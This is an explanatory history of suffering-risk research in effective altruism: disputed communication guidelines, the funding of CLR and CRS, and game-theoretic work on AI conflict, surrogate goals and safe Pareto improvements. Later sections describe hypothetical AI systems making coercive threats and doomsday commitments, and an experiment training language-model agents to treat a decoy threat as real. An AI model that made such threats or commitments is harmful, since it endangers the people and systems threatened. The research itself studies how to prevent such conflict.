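On 18 July 2019, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent both sets of guidelines to Knutsson, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. Knutsson objected, and by the end of the month he had proposed that FRI remove him from its website. He published his criticism in October (Knutsson, 2019).

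He thought it corrupting for a funder's employee and the managers of an organization it funded to privately coordinate what people should write about ethics. Someone reading an article would not know that its author had agreed to play down one view and cite the defenders of another. Several works on EAF's list were by people who had written or endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Beckstead had argued in his dissertation that the future has astronomically great expected value if humanity may survive for millions of years, which is nearly the opposite of the belief EAF wanted to promote less. Knutsson gathered from another conversation that Beckstead had been involved in that part of EAF's text.

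Knutsson understood from Torges that the guidelines were binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. Someone also told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

Knutsson saw the guidelines as part of a longer pattern. CEA had compiled a syllabus for university teachers with seven readings on the far future. He said that all but one took essentially the same ethical position, and that the exception, a survey, left out pessimists such as the philosopher David Benatar. He also recalled that Gloor and MacAskill once discussed a compromise in which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or three times as important as happiness. He didn't know whether they had reached an agreement, but thought nobody should settle such questions in private.

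His most serious examples concern academic work. A familiar objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would approve of destroying the world to end suffering. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would approve of killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. After a journal accepted the paper, Torges wrote to ask Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. In the September version of EAF's guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues link to the paper on the same page as their advice about risky content.

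Knutsson also told Torges about a seminar in which a philosophy professor planned to argue that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson didn't know what Torges said, and would not have minded if it was just a warning about extremists. In September somebody quoted Knutsson's paper in a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken to this person before the question was posted, and might have discouraged the post if it had been about "world destruction".

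Knutsson did not report that any of these approaches stopped a publication, and people often suggest changes to each other's papers. But a suggestion carries more weight from an organization that gives grants. Knutsson was in a position to refuse, but a researcher hoping for EAF's support might have found refusing harder.

Knutsson doubted that the fear of violence was the whole explanation. Some of the people behind Beckstead's guidelines had promoted views close to utilitarianism, which can also justify killing if the results are good enough. He suspected that they were mainly worried about killing that would prevent a vast and happy future, and that they wanted to suppress ethical views that competed with their own.

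He had no direct evidence of such motives, and both documents warn people against acting alone for the greater good, whatever they expect of the future. But he had found a gap in EAF's argument, since a naive consequentialist who takes ideas seriously and expects a wonderful future might also kill to protect it. Beckstead asked optimists only to qualify their optimism, whereas EAF asked pessimists not to mention their pessimism at all.

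After publishing the essay, Knutsson tried to get answers from both organizations. Knutsson (2019) reported that November that he had asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, whether Beckstead had influenced their content, and whether the organization had ever privately encouraged a grantee not to write favourably about pessimism. A communications officer replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page.

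Torges was no more forthcoming when Knutsson (2019) asked whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to recommend his dissertation. He said he could not share further information, and later that EAF was not interested in discussing the matter with Knutsson. These replies reflected poorly on both organizations, since both advertised their openness. The answers would not necessarily have been damaging, because an organization may have other reasons for not engaging with a hostile critic.

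Knutsson admitted that he lacked conclusive evidence for everything he raised, and thought Torges was a nice person who sincerely wanted to reduce suffering. He no longer had the version of the guidelines that Torges had shown him in July, and EAF would not give it to him. He believed that EAF had revised it after his complaints and may have toned down the worst passages.

### Publication and defence

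EAF published both sets of guidelines in the same end-of-year update in December 2019. It said that some community members had suggested publishing them and that it agreed. It also listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes of the year, saying that it had not asked for feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

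The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) presented the guidelines as part of a four-year effort to bring people working on s-risks closer to other longtermists. The two groups had rarely collaborated until 2018, and research on s-risks had received less attention as a result. In response to feedback it had requested from the wider community, EAF had shifted from publicly advocating its moral views towards research on preventing s-risks.

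In the comments, one reader called the exchange asymmetric. Astronomical suffering is terrible on almost any moral view, so classical utilitarians gave up very little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own ethics. The reader thought more attention to s-risks might still be a big win, though people who wanted to spread suffering-focused values could see the arrangement as a loss.

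Vollmer replied that both documents asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and arguments that mattered to the other side. He thought balanced arguments would also persuade more effective altruists. EAF's earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics had received little engagement, unlike its recent workshops and drafts. He said that most feedback on the guidelines had been positive, and that EAF could change or abandon them if they worked badly. The reader still saw a difference in what each side had to do, but accepted that it might be fair.

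Beckstead's guidelines address only part of the objection, which the reader had raised before seeing them. Beckstead asks writers to admit when they are assuming that it is good to create happy people, which many suffering-focused people deny. He also gives them a list of readings on s-risks that EAF had recommended. But he doesn't ask them to present the best arguments for the Asymmetry, mention how many people accept it, or reconsider publishing.

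The same reader asked whether people could still argue against giving priority to extinction risks, or in favour of voluntary human extinction. Vollmer replied briefly that the first seemed fine but the second might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context. He said his reply left out some nuance and invited the reader to get in touch before writing about either, so writers still had to ask EAF privately where the limits were, even though the guidelines were public.

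### After 2019

EAF had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, by which time it was working as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR postponed the evaluation by a few months. A year later, more than two years after the grant, CLR reported in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that it had talked to staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, about the guidelines and extended its commitment to them until at least the end of 2022. It had spent less time on the evaluation than it wanted, and planned a more thorough one.

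The guidelines then disappeared from CLR's annual reports. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* did not announce that they had been renewed, revised or ended, and Clifton, by then executive director, did not mention them in the 2023 review either. The commitment may simply have lapsed.

Even so, CLR staff wrote in the 2022 review that they communicated carefully about s-risks, which limited their options for outreach. They also left much of their research unpublished because they thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. This caution went further than the 2019 guidelines, which encouraged people to write publicly about practical ways to reduce s-risks.

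### Whether the guidelines loosened anything

The guidelines made it easier for people who worked mainly on extinction to raise s-risks. Torges told Knutsson that by July 2019 EAF had been able to comment on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. EAF expected more such opportunities, and thought such widely read works would do more for the discussion than its own.

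In the same message, however, Torges wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". EAF thus expected to say less even about s-risks themselves, while better-known authors said more. S-risks had also been discussed openly before. Althaus and Gloor had published their case in 2016, and Daniel had spoken at a large EA conference in 2017. Beckstead put both on his reading list. He also encouraged people who did not share EAF's values to discuss the subject, but even they were to suggest ways of preventing astronomical harm only to receptive audiences.

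For pessimists, the guidelines made the norms for public discussion stricter. Eight years after Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering, EAF was advising its community to avoid pessimistic conclusions in public, or at least to surround them with counterarguments. Nobody can say how much writing this prevented, because there is no record of the articles people decided not to write.

The guidelines had much less effect on the discussion of specific scenarios. Vollmer and colleagues discouraged gratuitously vivid descriptions and any mention of methods for causing extinction, but they set no rule about how much detail to give on, say, threats between AI systems.

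People who wanted nothing from EAF or its funders could ignore the advice. Knutsson kept writing about these questions, and in March 2025 the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* published Knutsson's article considering trade-offs between preventing extinction and s-risks. About a week later, someone recommended it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a perfect fit for the forum's Existential Choices Debate Week.

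## The organizations and their funding

Knutsson could keep writing about s-risks without an organization behind him, as Tomasik had in 2011, but few people can do that for long. An organization can pay people to think about s-risks full time, invite AI researchers to discuss ideas they might never have looked up, and give newcomers somewhere to apply. The founders of organizations in this field also had to decide whether to put the word "suffering" in the name.

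### From volunteers to a London office

The Center on Long-Term Risk traces its history to a student group started in Switzerland in 2011. According to the center's *Transparency* page, FRI had no expenses in 2013, its first year, because volunteers did all the work, and it spent $28,422 in 2014.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) at first treated s-risks as one cause among many. It campaigned successfully for the city of Zurich to raise its annual overseas aid from $3 million to $8 million. In 2018 it raised about $5 million for charity from professional poker players. It also worked on farmed and wild animal welfare. By 2019 it had handed over much of this work and made s-risks its focus. It also moved from Berlin to London, partly to be near other researchers there and in Oxford.

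EAF ran three workshops on s-risks from AI in 2019. Junior researchers met for two days in Berlin in March. In May, 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy met in the San Francisco Bay Area, from institutions including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A mixed group, more experienced than the Berlin one, met for three days near London in November. EAF called the Berlin and London events "S-risk research workshop", but it called the Bay Area one "Preventing disvalue from AI".

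The Bay Area participants rated attending, on average, as about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. People who accept such an invitation are likely to give generous ratings, but EAF also reported that the workshops had influenced some participants' later research. Only two years after Daniel's talk in Boston, people from leading AI labs were spending two and a half days on the subject. But they attended by invitation, and the nine articles and working papers EAF circulated among participants that year were internal.

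EAF also made six grants worth $221,306 through a fund for work on s-risks. Another $600,000 stayed in the fund, partly because EAF could not hire someone to help with grantmaking. It budgeted $994,000 for 2020, enough for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, and had reserves for 15 months. EAF lacked staff more than money. It had produced less written research than it wanted and had no experienced lead researcher. It hoped Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics, would take on that role in mid-2020.

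### The 2020 renaming

In March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF kept its own name only for legal purposes. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave mostly practical reasons. Its staff found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for a small group that also made grants, hosted workshops and gave career advice. British law also restricts use of the word "institute". EAF had stopped coordinating effective altruists in the German-speaking countries, so its name no longer suited it, and people could easily confuse the name with that of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

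The staff started with over 600 ideas for a name, and one of their criteria was that it sound respectable to academics. They put "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement instead of the name because, in their experience, academics and others outside EA tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. They hoped "risk" would still convey that they were trying to prevent something bad.

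This reason is closer to the worry about credibility than to concerns about extortion or violence, since a professor who expects activism may never read the research. But the new name was no less open about the subject than the old one, because "Foundational Research Institute" mentioned neither suffering nor risk.

### A second organization

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding made the opposite choice. They founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to its EA Forum entry. The reader who had called the guidelines asymmetric had already suggested, in the comments on EAF's 2019 review, having two organizations, one to work on s-risks and emphasize moral uncertainty and the other to emphasize suffering-focused views.

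Roughly speaking, CLR came to concentrate on conflict between AI systems, after EAF had moved away from promoting its moral views in public, while CRS worked on both the ethics and the risks. In its *Strategic plan*, CRS promises to cooperate with people who have other priorities, but holds that the suffering-focused perspective deserves priority in its own right and that others have often neglected it.

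In September 2020 Baumann invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to ask anything about the new organization, and many asked about ethics. One reader was baffled by a Facebook poll in which Baumann and Vinding had answered that no amount of happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava. Baumann replied that the answer concerned a trade-off in Baumann's own life, and that nobody had to share it to consider s-risks a priority. Baumann also called it a misconception that suffering-focused views in general have dangerous implications, such as that destroying the world would be good. EAF had wanted its writers to be very careful with that subject, but Baumann raised it unprompted and dealt with it in a few sentences.

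When asked what success would look like in ten years, Baumann hoped that many more thoughtful people would care about s-risks and that research on them would have a place in universities or other social movements. The questioner pointed out that CLR might achieve this without CRS. Baumann had said that CRS had no procedure for measuring its impact and that doing so would be incredibly hard for this kind of work.

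The two organizations have always had close ties. Baumann recommended both to donors, wrote about malevolent leaders with David Althaus of CLR, and was on CLR's board by 2022. Tomasik advises CRS, and Knutsson, the guidelines' chief critic, has worked for it part-time.

CRS has always been cheap to run, and for years it spent around $125,000 annually. In 2025 it announced that its team had grown from three people to seven and that it would need at least $200,000 for the next year (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). One reader wondered how seven people could manage on a sum that some organizations would spend on a single salary. A co-founder explained that many of them worked part-time, so the team was equivalent to only about five full-time staff, that pay was moderate, and that the co-founder didn't need a regular salary.

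All of the Center for Reducing Suffering's (CRS) money came from individual donors, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). This kept CRS free of the kind of influence that Knutsson thought Open Philanthropy had over EAF, but it also left CRS fragile. Half of the $200,000 it hoped to raise was for keeping its key staff.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has used its growth partly to recruit. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024) reported the launch of its first s-risk fellowship, and CRS opened applications for a second in late 2025. In 2026, Zoé Roy-Stang of CRS advertised a six-week online course on suffering-focused ethics. Alongside its *Essay contest* on space expansion and future suffering, CRS invited supporters to a call in December 2026 about its next plans. These include starting a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027 and hiring up to two new researchers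 in AI or space governance, for whom CRS is trying to raise $100,000.

### CLR's growth and setbacks

CLR grew much larger than CRS. It became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021 and had about nine researchers a year later. After what it called "recent events" left it short of money, CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. It wanted at least $750,000 to extend its reserves from six months to nine, which implies that even after the cuts it was spending about $250,000 a month, or $3 million a year, three times its 2020 budget.

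The number of people committed to the subject grew more slowly. In 2022 CLR's staff had individual contact with over 150 people who might contribute, and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could be really valuable. They also held a retreat for about 30 people. They called the growth of their community modest and expected it to stagnate unless they reached more people within EA.

CLR trained more people than it kept. Former summer fellows joined AI safety and research organizations such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left for OpenAI. Some of them presumably took an understanding of s-risks with them. By then CLR had also published a testimonial from Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, who was glad that someone was doing CLR's job. Soares thought CLR spent effort on obvious dead ends but that nobody else was even trying, although CRS also worked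 on s-risks.

In January 2025 Clifton stepped down as executive director. He explained in a statement published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) that arguments had increasingly convinced him that nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks will decrease or increase suffering overall. The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton took a part-time job leading animal welfare grants at Polaris Ventures, a funder, though he was unsure whether the same doubts undermined that work too.

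Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who had both joined CLR through its summer fellowship, took over. They accepted that the long-term effects of actions are hard to predict, and that it is especially hard to be sure of helping when the disaster is unlikely, but they still thought CLR's work should continue. In August Taylor left for Forethought, another research organization, expecting to do more good by working on other longtermist priorities. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took charge of the experimental research.

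The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes the effects of all these departures. CLR kept up its career calls and finished a first introductory course, but gave lower priority to building a wider community. Its fifth summer fellowship received a record number of applications, but CLR limited the group to four so that it could mentor the fellows well and keep its standards high. For 2026 it wanted to raise $400,000 to hire up to four researchers and a community coordinator and to keep a year's reserves. This target did not include money CLR already had, so it should be compared with the $185,000 that EAF sought in 2019, not with EAF's whole budget.

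The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had recovered somewhat by the middle of 2026. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports eight summer fellows, twice as many as the year before, and 15 people its staff had mentored through an outside program. CLR also began taking on research affiliates, who work independently on s-risks. One researcher joined the team in June, but another had gone on sabbatical in May and might not return. CLR planned a four-week online course for August, partly to find future staff, because it had "very limited capacity" for its research on how AI systems could bargain without disastrous conflict.

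### Larger funders with broader aims

Baumann observed in 2020 that there was less money for s-risks than for other longtermist causes, because Open Philanthropy, EA's biggest funder, did not focus on them. This seems compatible with EAF's unspent $600,000, since a new organization can badly need money while an established fund lacks people to distribute its money. Open Philanthropy did support EAF in 2019, and the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry records more than $1.2 million from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by June 2022.

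Macroscopic Ventures, a much richer funder, has close ties to CLR. It began in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, before taking its current name. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry puts its assets in 2022 at around $200 million. It was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic and gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. It now has a team of 14 and makes up to $100 million a year in grants and investments.

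It funds work related to several suspected causes of s-risks: conflict between AI systems, malevolent or fanatical leaders, and the welfare of AI systems. It has also given money to CLR. But it funds work on animal welfare and AI policy too, and describes its aim as a future guided by reason and compassion, so not all of its spending should be counted as spending on s-risks.

In 2021 it committed $15 million to create the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems, people and institutions can cooperate. On the foundation's website, the funder stated the aim of improving "the quality of life of future generations". Neither that statement nor the foundation's mission, which is to make advanced AI better at cooperating "for the benefit of all", mentions suffering.

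The connection with s-risks is nevertheless easy to document. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said in its review of 2021 that it had helped the field of cooperative AI grow by advising this funder. Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board in 2022, was on the foundation's list of prospective trustees in 2021. Clifton has since become a trustee as well as a grantmaker at Macroscopic. The foundation has also paid for some of CLR's research. CLR has other donors, but part of its support comes from a small group of people who know one another well.

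The Cooperative AI Foundation has also attracted people and money from far outside that circle. Its trustees include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. In June 2026 it launched a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. These partners probably have reasons other than s-risks for wanting AI systems to cooperate. The foundation warns on its website that an AI able to commit itself to honouring agreements could also commit itself to coercive threats. Such threats are CLR's main fear, but people can recognise the problem without believing in s-risks.

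### More people or just more attention

The field grew between 2013 and 2022, from a few volunteers to an organization spending millions of dollars a year. The evidence of growth since then is mixed. CLR cut its budget and lost two leaders. CRS more than doubled its staff, but its expected budget for 2026 was a fifth of what CLR had planned to spend in 2020. CLR received a record number of applications, which suggests that interest outgrew the number of places, although some applicants may have wanted any job in AI safety. Funding for neighbouring subjects such as cooperative AI has grown far more.

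The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still chooses its words to suit the audience. Its *About us* page describes its mission as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, and states only further down that its main ethical concern is reducing involuntary suffering. Its forum profile and annual reviews, which mostly reach effective altruists, use the term "s-risks". In its *2025 Plans*, CLR aimed to build a reputation among AI labs and safety researchers with an "externally legible" research agenda. CLR's purpose is easy to find, but the organization evidently still doubts that it should introduce itself with the word "suffering".

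Such wording could also have reasons other than caution. Baumann suggested in 2020 that "worst-case outcomes" might be a better phrase than "s-risks", because s-risks differ in severity by many orders of magnitude and a definition with a single threshold hides this.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's neutral language is harder to interpret. Its founders may have thought that talk of astronomical suffering would put off potential partners, or they may have wanted a foundation with broader aims than CLR's. Either way, scientists it funds can help make s-risks less likely without having heard of them.

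## Research on conflict and malice in AI systems

Scientists could contribute to research on s-risks without knowing it only after someone had turned those risks into questions that made sense without reference to s-risks. CLR's researchers and their collaborators did this for threats and cruelty, two of the most frightening parts of the subject. They studied threats with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Several years later, they began to study cruelty by training language models and testing what made them malicious.

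### Why Clifton singled out conflict

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposed a research agenda for preventing disastrous conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning ones that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton calls the danger "cooperation failure", which covers destructive wars, coercion, and situations where everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has a reason not to.

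He expected the losses from failed bargaining to grow with the power of the parties. He also expected machines to bargain differently from people. An AI might be able to prove that it will keep a promise, rewrite its own goals, build a successor with different ones, or predict another AI by reading its code. Any of these abilities could help an AI make threats as well as agreements.

Making AI systems faithful to their owners would not remove the risk of conflict, since the owners may want incompatible things. Conflict could also occur between humans who merely use powerful AI tools. Like Yudkowsky before him, Clifton thought threats could be especially costly when aimed at powerful agents that represent human values.

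War is puzzling even among humans, because it destroys things the two sides could have divided. Clifton started from political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states still fight. They may not trust each other to honour a settlement. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff. Or the prize may be impossible to divide.

The last of these has a solution, which Clifton took from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If both trust a computer simulation of the war, they can let one random run of it decide who gets the territory. Their expected shares are 60 and 40, so each is better off by the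 20 it would have lost by fighting. That leaves distrust and private information as the main causes of war, and Clifton built much of the agenda around them.

### Commitments, bargaining and learning agents

LessWrong users had dismissed Roko's basilisk partly because carrying out a threat after the fact gains the threatener nothing. By the same reasoning, targets should always refuse and nobody should bother to make threats. Clifton gave several reasons not to rely on this argument. A threatener may want a reputation for carrying out its threats, or may have committed itself in advance to doing so. People also punish others at their own expense, and an AI trained on human behaviour could learn to do the same. For example, people reject an insultingly small share of a sum of money even though they then get nothing.

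The ability to bind oneself can also be dangerous, as Clifton illustrated with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In his version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both want to do it first, and they may do it at the same moment and crash. Even if neither driver can commit in advance, the game has an equilibrium in which each drives on one time in ten and they crash on average once in every hundred games, which would be an alarming rate if a crash meant a war between superintelligences.

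Transparency between rivals may let one country catch the other building a doomsday machine in time to object. But a doomsday machine deters only people who know about it, so transparency also gives countries more reason to build one.

Computer programs that can read each other's code are an extreme case of transparency. Clifton described a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits such a program. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to another. In practice, the difficulty is ensuring that the code determines what the player does, since a robot's published program may output "cooperate" while its hand presses the button to defect.

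Clifton also suggested that agents make more careful commitments. An agent could vow to fight unless it gets a certain share, rather than unless it gets the whole prize. Two agents who calculate the same fair share will then never fight. But there are several reasonable ways to calculate a fair share. One maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and another maximizes the smaller gain, so agents who choose different formulas can still make incompatible vows.

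Clifton sketched a similar scheme for agents that learn by trial and error. The agents first agree on a measure of their joint welfare and adopt the strategies that maximize it. Each then punishes the other if it detects cheating. Punishing forever deters cheating in theory, but an agent that mistook an accident for cheating would never stop punishing. Clifton considered permanent punishments extremely dangerous and preferred more forgiving ones.

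Economists, political scientists and machine-learning researchers already worked on most of these topics. Clifton's contribution was largely to collect them and explain why they might matter much more once AI systems were in charge. He also warned that the research might make threats more effective by improving the understanding of commitment, and he noted the argument that naive mathematical models had done harm in Cold War strategy.

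### Surrogate goals

One proposal in the agenda, surrogate goals, came from unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld at CLR in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year.

Surrogate goals resemble Yudkowsky's decoy for AI designers. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice stays alive.

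Suppose A threatens B and demands 10, and B gives in 80% of the time. When B refuses, A carries out the threat, and A loses 1 while B loses 20.

- B expects to lose 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.
- A expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8.

Now suppose an AI agent bargains for B and is exactly as averse to the sphere as B is to the original harm. The agent again refuses 20% of the time, and A again loses 1 by making the sphere, so A still expects to gain 7.8. B loses 10 when the agent gives in but nothing when A makes a sphere, so B's real expected loss falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The surrogate goal eliminates B's expected loss from threats that A carries out. It doesn't stop the extortion, and Baumann says it isn't meant to.

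The surrogate works only if A is willing to switch targets. If B's agent secretly cares less about spheres and refuses 30% of the time, a threat to make one is worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 to A, who will go back to threatening B. Clifton therefore suggested slightly reducing what A loses by carrying out a threat against the surrogate. If A loses 0.9 instead of 1 by making the sphere, and B's agent refuses only 20% of the time, the threat is worth 7.82, which is just enough to make A switch.

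If the surrogate goal made such a convenient target that A made threats 50% more often, B's expected loss would be back at 12. Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive as before. If a surrogate goal made threats less attractive, a threatener might punish B for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at something B really cares about. This balance is hard to strike because costs change. For example, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap.

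The threatener also has to believe that the agent's new goal is real. The agent could announce the goal, but the threatener might suspect a trick, and once the agent has adopted the goal, it has a reason to keep quiet about it. Baumann hoped that advanced AI systems could check each other's goals by running accurate simulations, or that developers could build surrogate goals in from the start. Clifton was less sure, since an AI system may have no easily identifiable goals to check. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann added that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the other finds each threat.

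The surrogate goal must also concern something that rarely comes up, or the agent will waste effort on it. Preventing murder would be a poor choice for Alice, because a threat to kill her would threaten both goals at once. Even with a better one, Bob could threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann proposed making Alice's dread grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants more leverage can threaten to make a bigger one instead.

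Finally, the agent may not keep the surrogate goal. Yudkowsky had objected that a clever AI would drop it, and Baumann accepted that Alice might want to get rid of hers, or adopt another surrogate goal to protect the sphere. She would have to commit to keeping her new values. Baumann didn't know how she could best do that but, unlike Yudkowsky, didn't think the problem was insurmountable.

By 2026 researchers had tried surrogate goals on language models. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent should react the same way if the rival threatens to burn $100 instead. The team wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and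 compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat.

Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One was fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The other split the task into three separate requests. The first was to check whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the second was to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and the third was to reply to the rewritten version, which gave no sign that the real threat was harmless. This method also had the fewest side effects, because the model handled all other messages as usual.

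These experiments address only one condition, that the agent treats the two threats alike. They don't show that a rival would believe the agent does this, which Oesterheld and colleagues say is also necessary. The team did all its fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, which was long out of date by 2026. The model could only give in or refuse, while a real agent could also negotiate, stall or call the police.

### Safe Pareto improvements

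Surrogate goals turned out to be one type of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and usually leaves somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call one "safe" if the parties can be certain that it is an improvement without predicting how they would otherwise have bargained.

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or not, with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both raise armies, and if both then make demands, there is a devastating war. The parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions because they don't know what their country should demand.

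The parliaments can do better by jointly instructing their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a clash between two unarmed countries as if it were as bad as war. In each pair of numbers below, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed commissions pursue | What the unarmed countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
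| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country a payoff of 1 instead of -3. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, for example, they would clash once in 16 games, and each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know how often a clash will happen, because neither country does worse whatever the probability.

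This is why the safe improvement can work where a peace treaty could fail. The countries could agree to toss a coin for the desert, but each would first compare the coin toss with what it expected to get otherwise. If both were confident that the other would back down, neither would agree. Both can accept the safe improvement while still expecting the other to back down.

The proof assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is more doubtful, because human commissioners who knew that a clash was harmless might make bolder demands, whatever their contracts said. An AI agent whose goals really treated the clash as a disaster would not be tempted to do this. Each country's instruction also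 has to apply only if the other gives a matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

Later work has made safe Pareto improvements easier to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that the other side can check afterwards, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. Their *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) lets the players settle their dispute with meaningless tokens and then converts the result into real actions and payments.

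Their example is another version of Chicken. In a crash, each player loses 9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. No rational second player would concede, because swerving always gives them more. But the players can use this option through a binding contract. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the contract determines their actual moves and any payment between them. If the first player wrote "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in compensation, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both wrote "dare", the contract picks at random between a crash and a double swerve, so that each loses 2 on average instead of 9.

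Under this contract every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players' incentives stay the same, but nobody can do worse and most results are better. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays out according to the tokens, some improvement exists in almost any game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. All this assumes that somebody can enforce the contract, which is a lot to assume between rival AI systems or countries.

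### Whether anyone would agree to one

A change that would benefit everyone can still fail because nobody wants to be the first to accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements describes how this could happen. An agent that knows a breakdown in talks will do little damage may demand more, just as an insured driver may take more risks. An agent that refuses to take part might also bargain harder against those that do. Even willing parties may insist on different improvements, which would replace the old dispute with a new one.

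*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses these problems with programs that can renegotiate. In an example from the 2026 agenda, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get them. Each can add a clause to its program saying that, if the other program has a similar clause and their demands are incompatible, they will fight for control without the doomsday device. Neither system concedes anything by adding the clause, because its demand stays the same.

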